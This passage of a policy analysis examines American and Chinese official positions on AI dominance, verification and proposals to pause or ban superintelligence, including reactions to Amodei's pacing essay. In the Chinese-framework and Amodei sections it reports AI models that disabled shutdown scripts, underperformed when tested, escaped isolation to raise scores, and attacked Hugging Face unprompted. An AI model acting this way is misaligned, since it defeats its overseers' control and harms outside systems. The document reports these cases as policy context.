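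Trump probably didn't mean to rule out every kind of limit, although "anything to control or stifle SI" literally includes the guardrails he had accepted eleven days earlier. The word "globalist" suggests that he was thinking of international bodies, as Kratsios had been, rather than a bilateral agreement with Xi. But a pause or a ban would stifle AI on almost any reading, so the remark is the clearest recent evidence that he would refuse both, though he could reverse it in another speech.

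### Wanting to win and fearing to lose

The officials have given several reasons for the doctrine, and a mutual limit would address some much better than others. The most dramatic is that whoever wins the race gains lasting power. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won. Trump told CBS that if the United States didn't have the technology, China would, which would be "an unbelievable disadvantage". He has also said that whoever wins the AI race wins in general, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

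This argument combines a hope of winning with a fear of losing. If the United States is likely to win, a permanent ban would give up the benefits of winning. But if officials mainly want to stop China from winning, a ban that China obeyed would give them what they want.

In the worked example, whether the leader should accept a ban can depend on whether it wants to win or only to avoid losing. The leader had a 0.7 chance of coming first. Suppose it places no value on winning and cares only about the loss of 60 from coming second. The race is then worth −18 to it (0.3 × −60), even with no risk of catastrophe, so it should prefer a reliable ban even if the ban brought it no benefit. Bessent's September warning and the National Security Strategy's promise to prevent domination by others are both about avoiding a loss. But an official who takes the words "enhance" and "unchallenged" seriously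 wants to win, and would have to turn the same ban down.

A temporary pause reduces the fear of losing less than a permanent ban does, because the race resumes when the pause ends. Even with perfect verification, the leader would have a 0.3 chance of coming second, and perhaps a higher one if the follower used the pause to build chips or train engineers. An American official who believes that the winner takes everything should find a verified ban easier to accept than a verified pause, but would also demand closer verification.

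The AI Action Plan mostly relies on a weaker version of the argument, that a large AI ecosystem brings markets, influence over standards and military benefits. Countries can gain or lose these by degrees. A ban on superintelligence would still let companies compete for them with less capable AI, so the weaker argument gives little reason to reject a ban. A broad pause on training could be more disruptive, because competitors might win customers with cheaper models or better services while American laboratories waited.

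### Whether China would comply

American officials also argue against unilateral limits, whether permanent or temporary, by saying that China would carry on while the United States held back. In the CBS interview, Trump defended the American position by saying that "China has no guardrails". This is wrong about Chinese law, which has binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Whether China has domestic rules is also a separate matter from whether it would keep an agreement to stop at a certain level of capability, because a country could make or break such an agreement whatever its rules at home.

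A verified mutual limit would answer this objection. If American inspectors could reliably confirm that Chinese laboratories had stopped, American restraint would not put the country second. The disagreement would then be about whether the inspectors could see enough. The official texts do not deny that they could, but do not specify what evidence would be sufficient. This may be because officials think verification is hopeless, or because nobody has asked them to plan for it.

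Verification would raise the objection to international control again, though. An agreement that let Americans inspect Chinese data centres would presumably let Chinese or neutral inspectors into American ones. An administration that rejects "centralized control" by international bodies might find a permanent global inspectorate unacceptable even if it liked the ban. A bilateral arrangement would be easier to reconcile with the doctrine, especially if it relied on chips' reported locations and national intelligence. A fixed term might also help, because the inspectors' powers would expire with it.

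Trump's position on biological and nuclear weapons suggests that he doesn't object to verification in principle. In September 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance. Before the Shenzhen summit he told reporters that he wanted to discuss denuclearisation with Xi and Putin. He seems willing to consider limits on technologies he regards as mainly dangerous, but he regards AI as mainly good.

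### The cost to growth

The oldest argument in the doctrine is that regulation slows economic growth. It appears in the January 2025 fact sheet, in Vance's Paris speech and again at APEC, where Trump listed AI among his economic achievements. He also claimed there to have secured $22.2 trillion in new investment commitments, a total not specific to AI. Because Trump takes credit for an investment boom, he would risk being blamed if a limit on AI ended it.

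A mutual limit wouldn't answer this argument, however well inspectors verified it. It would stop China from gaining at American expense, but both countries would lose whatever the halted work would have produced. The size of that loss depends heavily on how long the limit lasts. If new frontier models added one percentage point a year to growth, an invented figure, a six-month pause would leave the economy about 0.5% smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a ten-year halt roughly 9% smaller. On cost alone, a government should find the pause easier to accept.

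But the two limits would probably cover different work. Most proposals for a pause would stop the training of all models above some size, including commercially useful ones. A ban on superintelligence could let companies keep improving lesser systems, so its early costs might be quite small, and investors would mainly give up profits they hoped for later. Those losses would be enormous if superintelligence would bring enormous growth. The official texts don't distinguish between the AI that companies sell now and AI that far exceeds the best humans, though the argument from growth is not equally strong for both.

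The administration doesn't treat growth as decisive. Export controls cost American chip companies sales in one of their largest potential markets, and officials have kept many of these controls because they believe security is worth the lost sales. They could accept a mutual limit for the same reason if they came to see superintelligence as a serious danger. Trump currently describes its dangers as manageable, and in September, when several AI executives were calling for slower development, he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as "a hoax".

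### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Another argument is that American leadership is itself a safety measure. Officials rarely spell it out, but the January 2025 order treats dominance as a means to human flourishing and national security, and Bessent's phrase about the responsibilities of leadership implies that the leader can be trusted with them. The strongest version of the argument is that somebody will build the most powerful AI, the United States would use it more responsibly than China, and a country with a comfortable lead can take time over safety without being overtaken.

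The argument has some force against any limit that reduces America's lead. It is much weaker against a permanent ban that works, because if nobody builds superintelligence, it doesn't matter who would have used it best. A verified pause would also make the lead less important while it lasted. The lead would matter again afterward, so Washington would probably insist on keeping its chip controls throughout the pause.

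The doctrine of dominance can even support a temporary pause. A country that is six months ahead could spend some of those months on safety and still finish first. This is the main practical use of a safety lead, and it doesn't require China's agreement. But a lead makes development safer only if the country is willing to use it, and the doctrine discourages that. Vance told his audience in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the race, and an administration committed to enhancing its dominance will tend to count a shrinking lead as a failure, whatever the time was used for.

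Estimates of the lead are also uncertain. CAISI estimated a lead of eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro, while the developer's own results imply two months. These estimates would justify pauses of very different lengths, and a president who relied on the larger one could lose the lead if it was too high.

### How firm the doctrine is

The record can support a more hopeful reading. In February 2025 the United States would not sign a non-binding statement on AI in Paris. By November 2026 it had started a dialogue on AI with China, agreed to an alert channel and sent its Treasury secretary to explain why both were needed. Trump dismissed fears about AI in September but accepted guardrails in November. Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" came less than two weeks before he met He Lifeng in New York, and may have been partly a bargaining position. As Fearon's model implies, a government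 that wants good terms has reason to hide how much it needs a deal.

American officials have become willing to discuss AI risk with China, but so far the change covers only talks and guardrails, which do not limit the race between the two countries. Bessent said that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. That could mean stronger measures later, or just as easily more testing and more alert channels.

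The doctrine also rests only on an executive order, a plan and a strategy, all of which a new president could replace without asking Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. They could pass guardrails with Trump's signature, or over his veto if enough Republicans joined them, but they can't make him negotiate a cap with China.

Trump's successor would not necessarily want to limit AI. Biden's administration introduced the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China in October 2022, and in his last week in office Biden signed an order on building the infrastructure for American competitiveness in AI. Trump revoked Biden's AI safety order on his first day back in office but left the infrastructure order in force until July 2025. A future president might drop the word "dominance" and the hostility to safety rules but keep the chip controls and the aim of staying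 ahead of China.

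## Chinese official texts on AI development, control and equality

American officials promise dominance in AI, while Chinese officials say that no country should dominate the technology and insist that humans must always keep control of it. The Chinese opposition to dominance could become an argument against a limit on superintelligence, and the insistence on human control could become an argument for one.

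Beijing has set out these principles in a series of texts. The foreign ministry issued the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The World AI Conference, held each July in Shanghai, released a Global AI Governance Action Plan in 2025. In June 2026 the government published a white paper on global governance. Xi gave the keynote address at that year's conference on 17 July, and China, as host, issued a Chair's Statement. An official standards committee released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in September. Xi's speech has the most authority of these texts. A chair's statement is only the host's summary, which the other participants do not sign.

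### What Beijing keeps asking for

Xi's keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The same phrase appears in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) and, in Chinese, in Framework 3.0, so it has become a stock phrase that any Chinese official can safely repeat.

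However, development usually comes before safety. Xi's first point was that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity", and safety was his second. He wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability. Safety is the tenth of 13 points in the 2025 plan, which Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces in full. The earlier points cover data centres, open-source software, training data and the use of AI in industry and public services, and one of them encourages "bold attempts and explorations".

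The Chair's Statement calls for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries" and for urgent action on the "unfair distribution of power". When the government presented the June white paper, Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's economic planning agency, similarly said that China firmly rejected technological monopolies, according to *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao Jia, 2026).

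Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. He named no country, but he must have had American chip controls in mind. The standards committee, TC260, was blunter in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which lists among AI's inherent safety risks the danger that certain countries will use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips and software. A Korean analysis, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, calls this clause the most notable in the document.

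The clause mixes a trade grievance with a safety problem, since a shortage of chips does not make a model harder to control. Beijing also uses export controls itself, and has threatened to withhold critical minerals. But the clause indicates that China would probably ask for relief from chip controls in return for a cap. If Washington offered a mutual limit and left its chip controls in place, Chinese officials could reply that the offer ignored a risk on China's official list.

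To promote these ideas, China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and has 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. It sits outside the United Nations, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although Beijing says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. According to the Chair's Statement, WAICO will support poorer countries in "accelerating AI development", so it is unlikely to be where countries negotiate a cap, at least at first.

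### "New historical injustice"

Near the end of his four points, Xi said that countries must "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", in a sentence about helping the Global South (developing countries) build its own AI capacity. As remedies, he offered 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for AI applications, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He did not connect "historical injustice" to limits on AI.

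The phrase may still have a wider meaning. A "new" injustice implies older ones, and Xi had begun his speech with the steam engine, electricity and the Internet. Many Chinese people would associate the steam engine with the century in which industrial powers defeated a China that had fallen behind. In August, Sun (2026), the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, restated the phrase as "AI injustice" in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, then immediately warned against letting "a few countries or companies" monopolise AI resources.

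Sun also spoke of helping "other Global South countries", which places China among the countries that might suffer the injustice. The English text of Xi's speech has no "other". In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's forum of specialists on the speech, the editor Johanna Costigan called China's claim to be part of the developing world increasingly strained. The claim is strange for the country with the second-best models. But it lets officials present a limit that keeps China second as another case of rich countries stopping others from following them, which is how China once described nuclear treaties.

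Whether a limit would lock in an American lead depends on its design. Suppose, on an invented scale, that the best American model scores 100 and the best Chinese one scores 90. A six-month pause on all progress would preserve the 10-point gap for six months, while a permanent freeze would preserve it indefinitely. The lock-in objection applies most clearly to the permanent freeze, which "historical injustice" would describe well.

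A ban on superintelligence differs from a freeze because it sets a ceiling above today's models. If the ceiling were 150 and both countries improved by 20 points a year, American laboratories, starting at 100, would reach it after two and a half years, and Chinese laboratories, starting at 90, after three. The two would then be level, so a permanent ceiling would not make the American lead permanent. Beijing's principle of equal rules is therefore a strong objection to a permanent freeze but a very weak one to a permanent ceiling, provided that the ceiling is well above both countries' models when it takes effect.

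But if export controls on chips held Chinese progress to 10 points a year, Chinese laboratories would need six years to reach the ceiling, and for most of that time they would be further behind than they are now. The principle also covers every country, and most have no frontier laboratories. A ceiling that Washington and Beijing agreed on and imposed on everyone else would resemble the monopoly that Sun warned against.

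### Warnings about losing control

Chinese concern about AI escaping control predates Xi's speech. The first version of the safety framework, in 2024, raised the possibility that AI could become autonomous and try to seize control from humans, as China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) reported. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the second version.

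TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, drew up Version 3.0 under the guidance of the cyberspace regulator. This version has more specific examples: models that refused to shut down and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The last example sounds like the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

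In the preface, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself and the better system then makes further improvements. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human prediction and control. A similar worry about speed lies behind proposals for pacing, but vigilance doesn't require anyone to slow down, and a page later the committee makes promoting innovation the "first priority". In the same paragraph, it supports research into common guidelines for catastrophic risks, a line that *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes from an earlier version. Such guidelines could eventually include a cap, but the line doesn't suggest one.

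The framework may have more influence than its status as guidance implies. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. China has also started drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report. A policy from May already requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking agents that misbehave. These safeguards all assume that somebody will be able to stop an agent when it goes wrong.

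Some of the AI dangers that worry Beijing come from American models. The same report describes an article in which Chen Yixin, the state security minister, warned that the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models could threaten China's critical infrastructure. Beijing therefore has a selfish reason to want a mutual cap, which would stop that threat from growing. The threat also gives it a reason to build equally strong models.

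### Silence on a pause or a ban

Xi's keynote, the Chair's Statement and the 2025 plan don't mention a pause, a ban or superintelligence. They neither endorse a limit on capability nor reject one as Trump did at the APEC summit. When reporters asked the foreign ministry in September about American appeals for slower development, its spokesman left the matter open too.

This silence is poor evidence of China's position, because a government that privately favoured a ban, opposed one or was undecided could have published the same texts. Endorsing a ban could weaken Beijing's bargaining position, while rejecting one would damage China's claim to be the responsible power. Xi's July 2026 speech is slight evidence that he was not enthusiastic about a ban. The Future of Life Institute had called for a prohibition nine months earlier, and his audience came from more than 100 countries and international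 organisations, so he had a good opportunity to start a campaign for one. But speeches to such a wide audience usually avoid contested proposals.

The Chair's Statement comes closest to supporting pacing in a line that leading AI companies should "advance R&D with prudence". This covers research as well as finished products, so it goes further than a rule on releasing models. However, it sets no speed, and since most of the leading companies are American, Beijing could ask for prudence without constraining its own companies much. By contrast, in *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, Fudan University scholar Yao Xu (2026) warned against "successive layers of restriction" that leave too little room for innovation. The state news agency published his interpretation of the statement, but it isn't official policy.

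The principle of human control could support a ban more strongly than any of these lines. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and made no exceptions. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, nobody could build one without breaking his rule. A Chinese official could therefore argue, without departing from Xi's words, for prohibiting superintelligence until people know how to control it.

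The argument depends on the premise that superintelligence is uncontrollable, which Xi has not stated, and on "control" meaning what AI safety researchers mean by it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, points out that in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A government that thinks of control mainly as supervising companies will probably believe it can manage superintelligence too.

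### Scientists, sceptics and who sets policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, collected the more encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The paper makes the fairly modest claim that China has long been willing to "engage on global AI governance", which is well short of being willing to accept a ban.

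Some of its evidence comes from senior officials. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and that humanity needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Both governments would need such an ability to carry out a pause, but Zhang probably meant switching off a dangerous system rather than halting a whole industry. MIRI also quotes the 2023 Initiative, in which the foreign ministry supported talks at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. Such an institution might one day administer a cap, or it might only share advice and training.

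The strongest statements come from scientists. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. At a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough, and no practical way to do it. If Xi accepted that, his rule about human control would count against building superintelligence. Zeng and Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist who has spoken of "existential risks" from AI, both help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

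These people advise the government or work for institutions it funds, but they do not set policy. Other state-supported experts have reached different conclusions. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank treats loss of control over human-level AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. Reuters also found that Chinese policymakers generally regard AI as powerful but governable.

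The DigiChina specialists, who were not replying to MIRI, were also cautious about Xi's speech. Arcesati noted that it was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but she was unsure whether China's leaders worry about AI systems pursuing their own goals. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before suggested that they may care more about preserving human judgment. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a change in emphasis, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their speeches. She thinks the change reflects the progress of Chinese models, which gives Beijing more reason to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. She left open whether it was strategic or opportunistic, and noted that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

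Sceptics can also point to where the government is directing its efforts. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched a plan called AI Plus to spread AI throughout society, according to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety by the state think tank CAICT. Sun said that China aims to have a "smart economy and smart society" by 2035. On the day of Xi's speech, the planning agency and other departments issued another plan, for international cooperation. Its measures include better access to computing power and more open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

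Like the American argument from growth, these plans are a stronger argument against a broad pause than against a ban on superintelligence. AI Plus aims to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices, and most of that could continue under such a ban.

The objection that scientists don't set policy is stronger, but experts' ideas sometimes reach the leadership. The fear of losing control of AI appeared in a technical committee's framework in 2024 and in a speech by Xi less than two years later. The proposal to slow down has so far reached only the state press. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), published in February under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry", excerpts an interview with Zeng, who said it was better to "slow down a bit" and make AI safe than to hurry into an irreversible situation. He said safety must be the first priority in developing superintelligence,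 whereas TC260 put innovation first seven months later.

*China Daily* is a state-owned newspaper published mainly in English for foreign readers, and the interviewer was a commentator for the *People's Daily*, the party's paper. Editors at such papers would be unlikely to print an argument that the leadership had forbidden. But *China Daily* labelled the piece as opinion and added that the views were not necessarily its own, so its publication shows only that Beijing tolerates the case for slowing down, at least when the readers are foreign. In the excerpts, Zeng doesn't say whether he supports a prohibition, but he does say that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. That duty would fall first on the United States, though it would almost certainly apply to China too.

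The editors introduced the interview by mentioning an open letter that called for a "temporary 'prohibition'" on superintelligence. They almost certainly meant the Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025, which sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but no end date. "Temporary" may have been loose wording. A Chinese official might also prefer to call a conditional prohibition temporary, because a country that expects to catch up would then not have to say it was giving up superintelligence for good.

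## How both governments reacted when a slowdown was proposed

The main American and Chinese policy texts don't discuss a mutual limit on AI, but officials in both countries have had chances to respond to other people's proposals for one. Three proposals since 2023 attracted wide attention: a six-month pause, an indefinite ban on superintelligence, and a slowdown of perhaps a year or two. A campaign group made the first two and the head of an AI company made the third, so both governments could ignore them, and they largely did until September 2026.

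### The six-month pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key actors. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't agree quickly, but it did not mention China.

No government imposed a pause. Two weeks after the proposal, President Biden said that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, and that companies should make sure their products were safe before releasing them, which is a guardrail rather than a pause. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, was more direct in May, saying he did not favour a six-month pause because potential adversaries overseas would not stop. Sherman was serving under Biden, so the American fear of stopping alone predates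 Trump's doctrine of dominance.

Beijing gave no formal answer either. In April 2023, its cyberspace regulator published draft rules for generative AI that covered content, training data and users but did not limit how capable the models could be. Later that month the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, called for attention to developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and to preventing its risks, but did not call for a pause.

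Chinese commentators disagreed about the letter. Yi Zeng signed it, and an institute he leads then polled several hundred Chinese people, who were much keener on safety rules for large models than on a pause. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the internet security company 360, argued in the same weeks that failing to develop AI was the greatest insecurity. His view was closer to the Politburo's, and it suited a country that was then well behind in AI. Baidu had introduced its first chatbot less than a week before the letter appeared. These views are too few to represent Chinese opinion as a whole.

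The letter is a useful test of the stalling objection because one of its most famous signatories, Elon Musk, was starting an AI company. He had registered xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out. He announced the company in July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

Musk could have gained from the pause without violating it. It covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the first Grok was much weaker. If every laboratory had complied, OpenAI could not have trained a successor to GPT-4 until late September, while xAI could have hired engineers, bought chips and trained its first model. Chinese companies could have done the same. The pause would have held back only a few laboratories, most of them American.

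Musk's conduct fits both a sincere wish for a pause and an attempt to catch up. He had been warning about AI for almost a decade, and thousands of people without an AI company signed too. Since nobody paused, he broke no promise, and a person who sincerely wanted everyone to stop might still start building when they didn't. A leader would therefore have been right to learn little from his support. A pause on everyone's growth in computing power, rather than only on the most powerful models, would have given followers less of an advantage, but they could then have complained that it locked in the leaders' position.

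### The prohibition proposed in October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition that would last until scientists and the public were satisfied, instead of for a fixed term. The statement was a single sentence that named no country and proposed no treaty or inspectors. Its American signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden. In China, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed it.

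Neither government is known to have replied. Trump and Xi met in South Korea eight days after the proposal, but their public accounts of the meeting focused on trade. Xi then used the APEC summit there to promote the organisation that became WAICO.

Beijing's silence is poor evidence that it does not regard a lasting prohibition as an especially dangerous form of lock-in. A foreign ministry has little reason to answer a one-sentence petition from a foreign non-profit, particularly when respected scientists at home have signed it. Silence is equally poor evidence that Washington could tolerate a prohibition.

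### What Amodei asked for in September 2026

Governments found the next proposal harder to ignore, because it came from the head of a leading laboratory. Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to give safety research and testing time to catch up, not to impose an outright halt. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

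He said his view had hardened because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being instructed to. He warned that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

His plan begins with evaluators working inside each laboratory, which Anthropic promised to accept regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to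 a full pause. The level just below the pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The piece objects that nobody has built a way to measure that speed, since outsiders can't tell such training from ordinary use.

The plan also has terms about China. According to OhmyNews, Amodei thought the United States could slow down only by as much as its lead over China, because projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if it slowed any further. To protect that lead, he wanted Washington to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. Stan (2026) writes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked for action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

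The plan depends heavily on these terms. Most estimates put the American lead at four to eight months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could no longer distil American models, adopt methods that others have proven or pick up leaked ideas. Cutting them off completely might therefore give American laboratories about a year to spend on safety.

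If China agreed to slow down, that would provide the same time without the United States needing a larger lead. But the harder Washington tries to widen its lead, the less reason Beijing has to agree. The New Indian Express makes a similar criticism using a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting when it sees a catastrophe as more damaging, and reducing its chip supply does not have that effect. Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing data with Beijing on AI incidents.

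### The American replies

Bessent had rejected a pause at a public event on 8 September, four days before the essay appeared. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Taken literally, Bessent's objection is to stopping alone, and it leaves open how he would respond if China agreed to stop too. The Center for American Progress suggested that Chinese cooperation might change his calculation, but admitted it might not. Beijing had not publicly said whether it would pause, so Bessent was predicting China's response rather than reporting a refusal.

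ChinaTalk's analysis also casts doubt on the idea that the United States must keep going if China does. Suppose that following American laboratories closely is worth six months of progress to Chinese ones. If the Americans held back each new model for an extra six months, the Chinese would have about six months less to learn from, and their relative positions might hardly change. (Holding back releases is not pacing, though, because the laboratories could keep improving their models in private.)

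Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took ten times as much, to use an illustrative figure, a laboratory that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by about 30% of a step. The argument is weaker if Chinese laboratories can make more of their own discoveries than ChinaTalk assumes. Still, Bessent's "can't" seems too strong for a modest slowdown.

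The day after the essay, Trump replied to the calls for a slowdown by saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026, an Associated Press story). In the same remarks, according to the Hong Kong news service etnet, he accepted that "we can" have guardrails but complained that negative forces were exaggerating the issue. On 14 September he went further, calling the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (WYSO, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

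Trump's objection is harder to meet than Bessent's. Good inspectors might reassure Bessent, but they could not satisfy Trump, who wants to win. Trump may not have meant to distinguish a mutual slowdown from a unilateral one, but nothing he said that week suggests he would have welcomed either.

Bessent also distrusted the companies' motives. On 15 September he told a House committee that the administration was "solving for both innovation and safety" but could not allow large laboratories "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit them. Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026) reports that he also defended restrictions on advanced chips and wanted more open American models to compete with Chinese ones.

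The administration had already restrained American companies without waiting for China to do the same. The Center for American Progress describes what amounts to a non-public licensing system. Officials used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The system exempted Chinese open models. The restrictions applied only to releasing models, so companies could still train better ones. But they burdened American companies and not their Chinese competitors, which Trump and Bessent said a slowdown must not do.

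### The Chinese replies

Chinese state media had begun to set terms before Amodei wrote his essay. On 30 August, the state broadcaster's account Yuyuan Tantian published "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease" (2026), which asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had become a symbol of overreach, surveillance and hegemony. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that the post also set two conditions for substantive talks with Washington.

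One condition was that all the participants together draw a clear line between genuine security threats and technological competition. The other was proof that the United States applied the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits to its own companies. The post's author described American "control" as an attempt to make China accept "an order partly defined by American companies".

Washington could meet much of the second condition. The Center for American Progress argued that American models already faced more restrictions in the United States than Chinese ones did, and that an Illinois law would require independent audits from 2028. The White House Accord later added external auditors, but only as a voluntary promise. The two governments would find it harder to agree on a genuine security threat, because American officials say chip controls protect national security, while Beijing regards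 them as competition disguised as security.

These conditions also allow for some kind of limit. The Center for American Progress mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The proposal might mean anything from shared safety tests to a cap on some capabilities. Bloomberg says officials often use the account to signal policy thinking, but a post on it is not an offer.

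The distillation dispute added to the tension. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale. China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless the next day and threatened to retaliate if Washington used it to pressure Chinese companies. OhmyNews reports that the ministry also said it was willing to hold constructive talks on AI on the basis of equality and mutual benefit.

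On 14 September, Reuters asked the foreign ministry about Amodei's essay, including his claim about the danger of a Chinese lead. In the Chinese text of his reply, published by the news site Guancha, spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to people "spreading threat narratives" (散播各种威胁叙事). That phrase fits Amodei's claim about a Chinese lead better than it fits warnings about AI. The reply became known through English-language reports as a complaint about "fearmongering", and Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) used the same word in its headline. English readers could easily think from this wording that Guo was dismissing fears about AI.

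Guo's next reply supports this reading. Bloomberg asked him to elaborate on the calls for a slowdown, and China's Foreign Ministry published his answer in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026* (2026). He said China had "noted" the American industry's remarks, and that AI's rapid development made it all the more important to regulate it precisely and strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". In the Chinese text, he added that individual countries or companies could hardly produce an effective solution alone, and he repeated China's support for the UN.

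Guo took the danger seriously, but his remedy for fast development was better safeguards, and he neither accepted nor rejected slower development. If Beijing had decided against any slowdown, it could easily have said so, since Trump had just done the same. But Beijing also didn't use the essay as an opening, as a government eager for a slowdown could have.

Other official responses were harsher. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry was treating a company director's essay as American policy on the same day that Trump was denouncing calls to slow down. Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Xiang Ligang, one of three researchers it interviewed, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying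 to slow China down. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same problem less angrily, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States kept restricting China's access to computing power.

OhmyNews concluded that China objected to American companies writing the rules for a slowdown, not to the slowdown itself. This is probably right about the foreign ministry, but the state press went further. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* describes a *China Daily* editorial that treated the calls by Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. Because Musk and Altman had publicly endorsed pacing but not the measures against China, the newspaper seems to have suspected the slowdown as well as the chip controls. The editorial nevertheless ended by urging China and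 the United States to cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

### What the three reactions have in common

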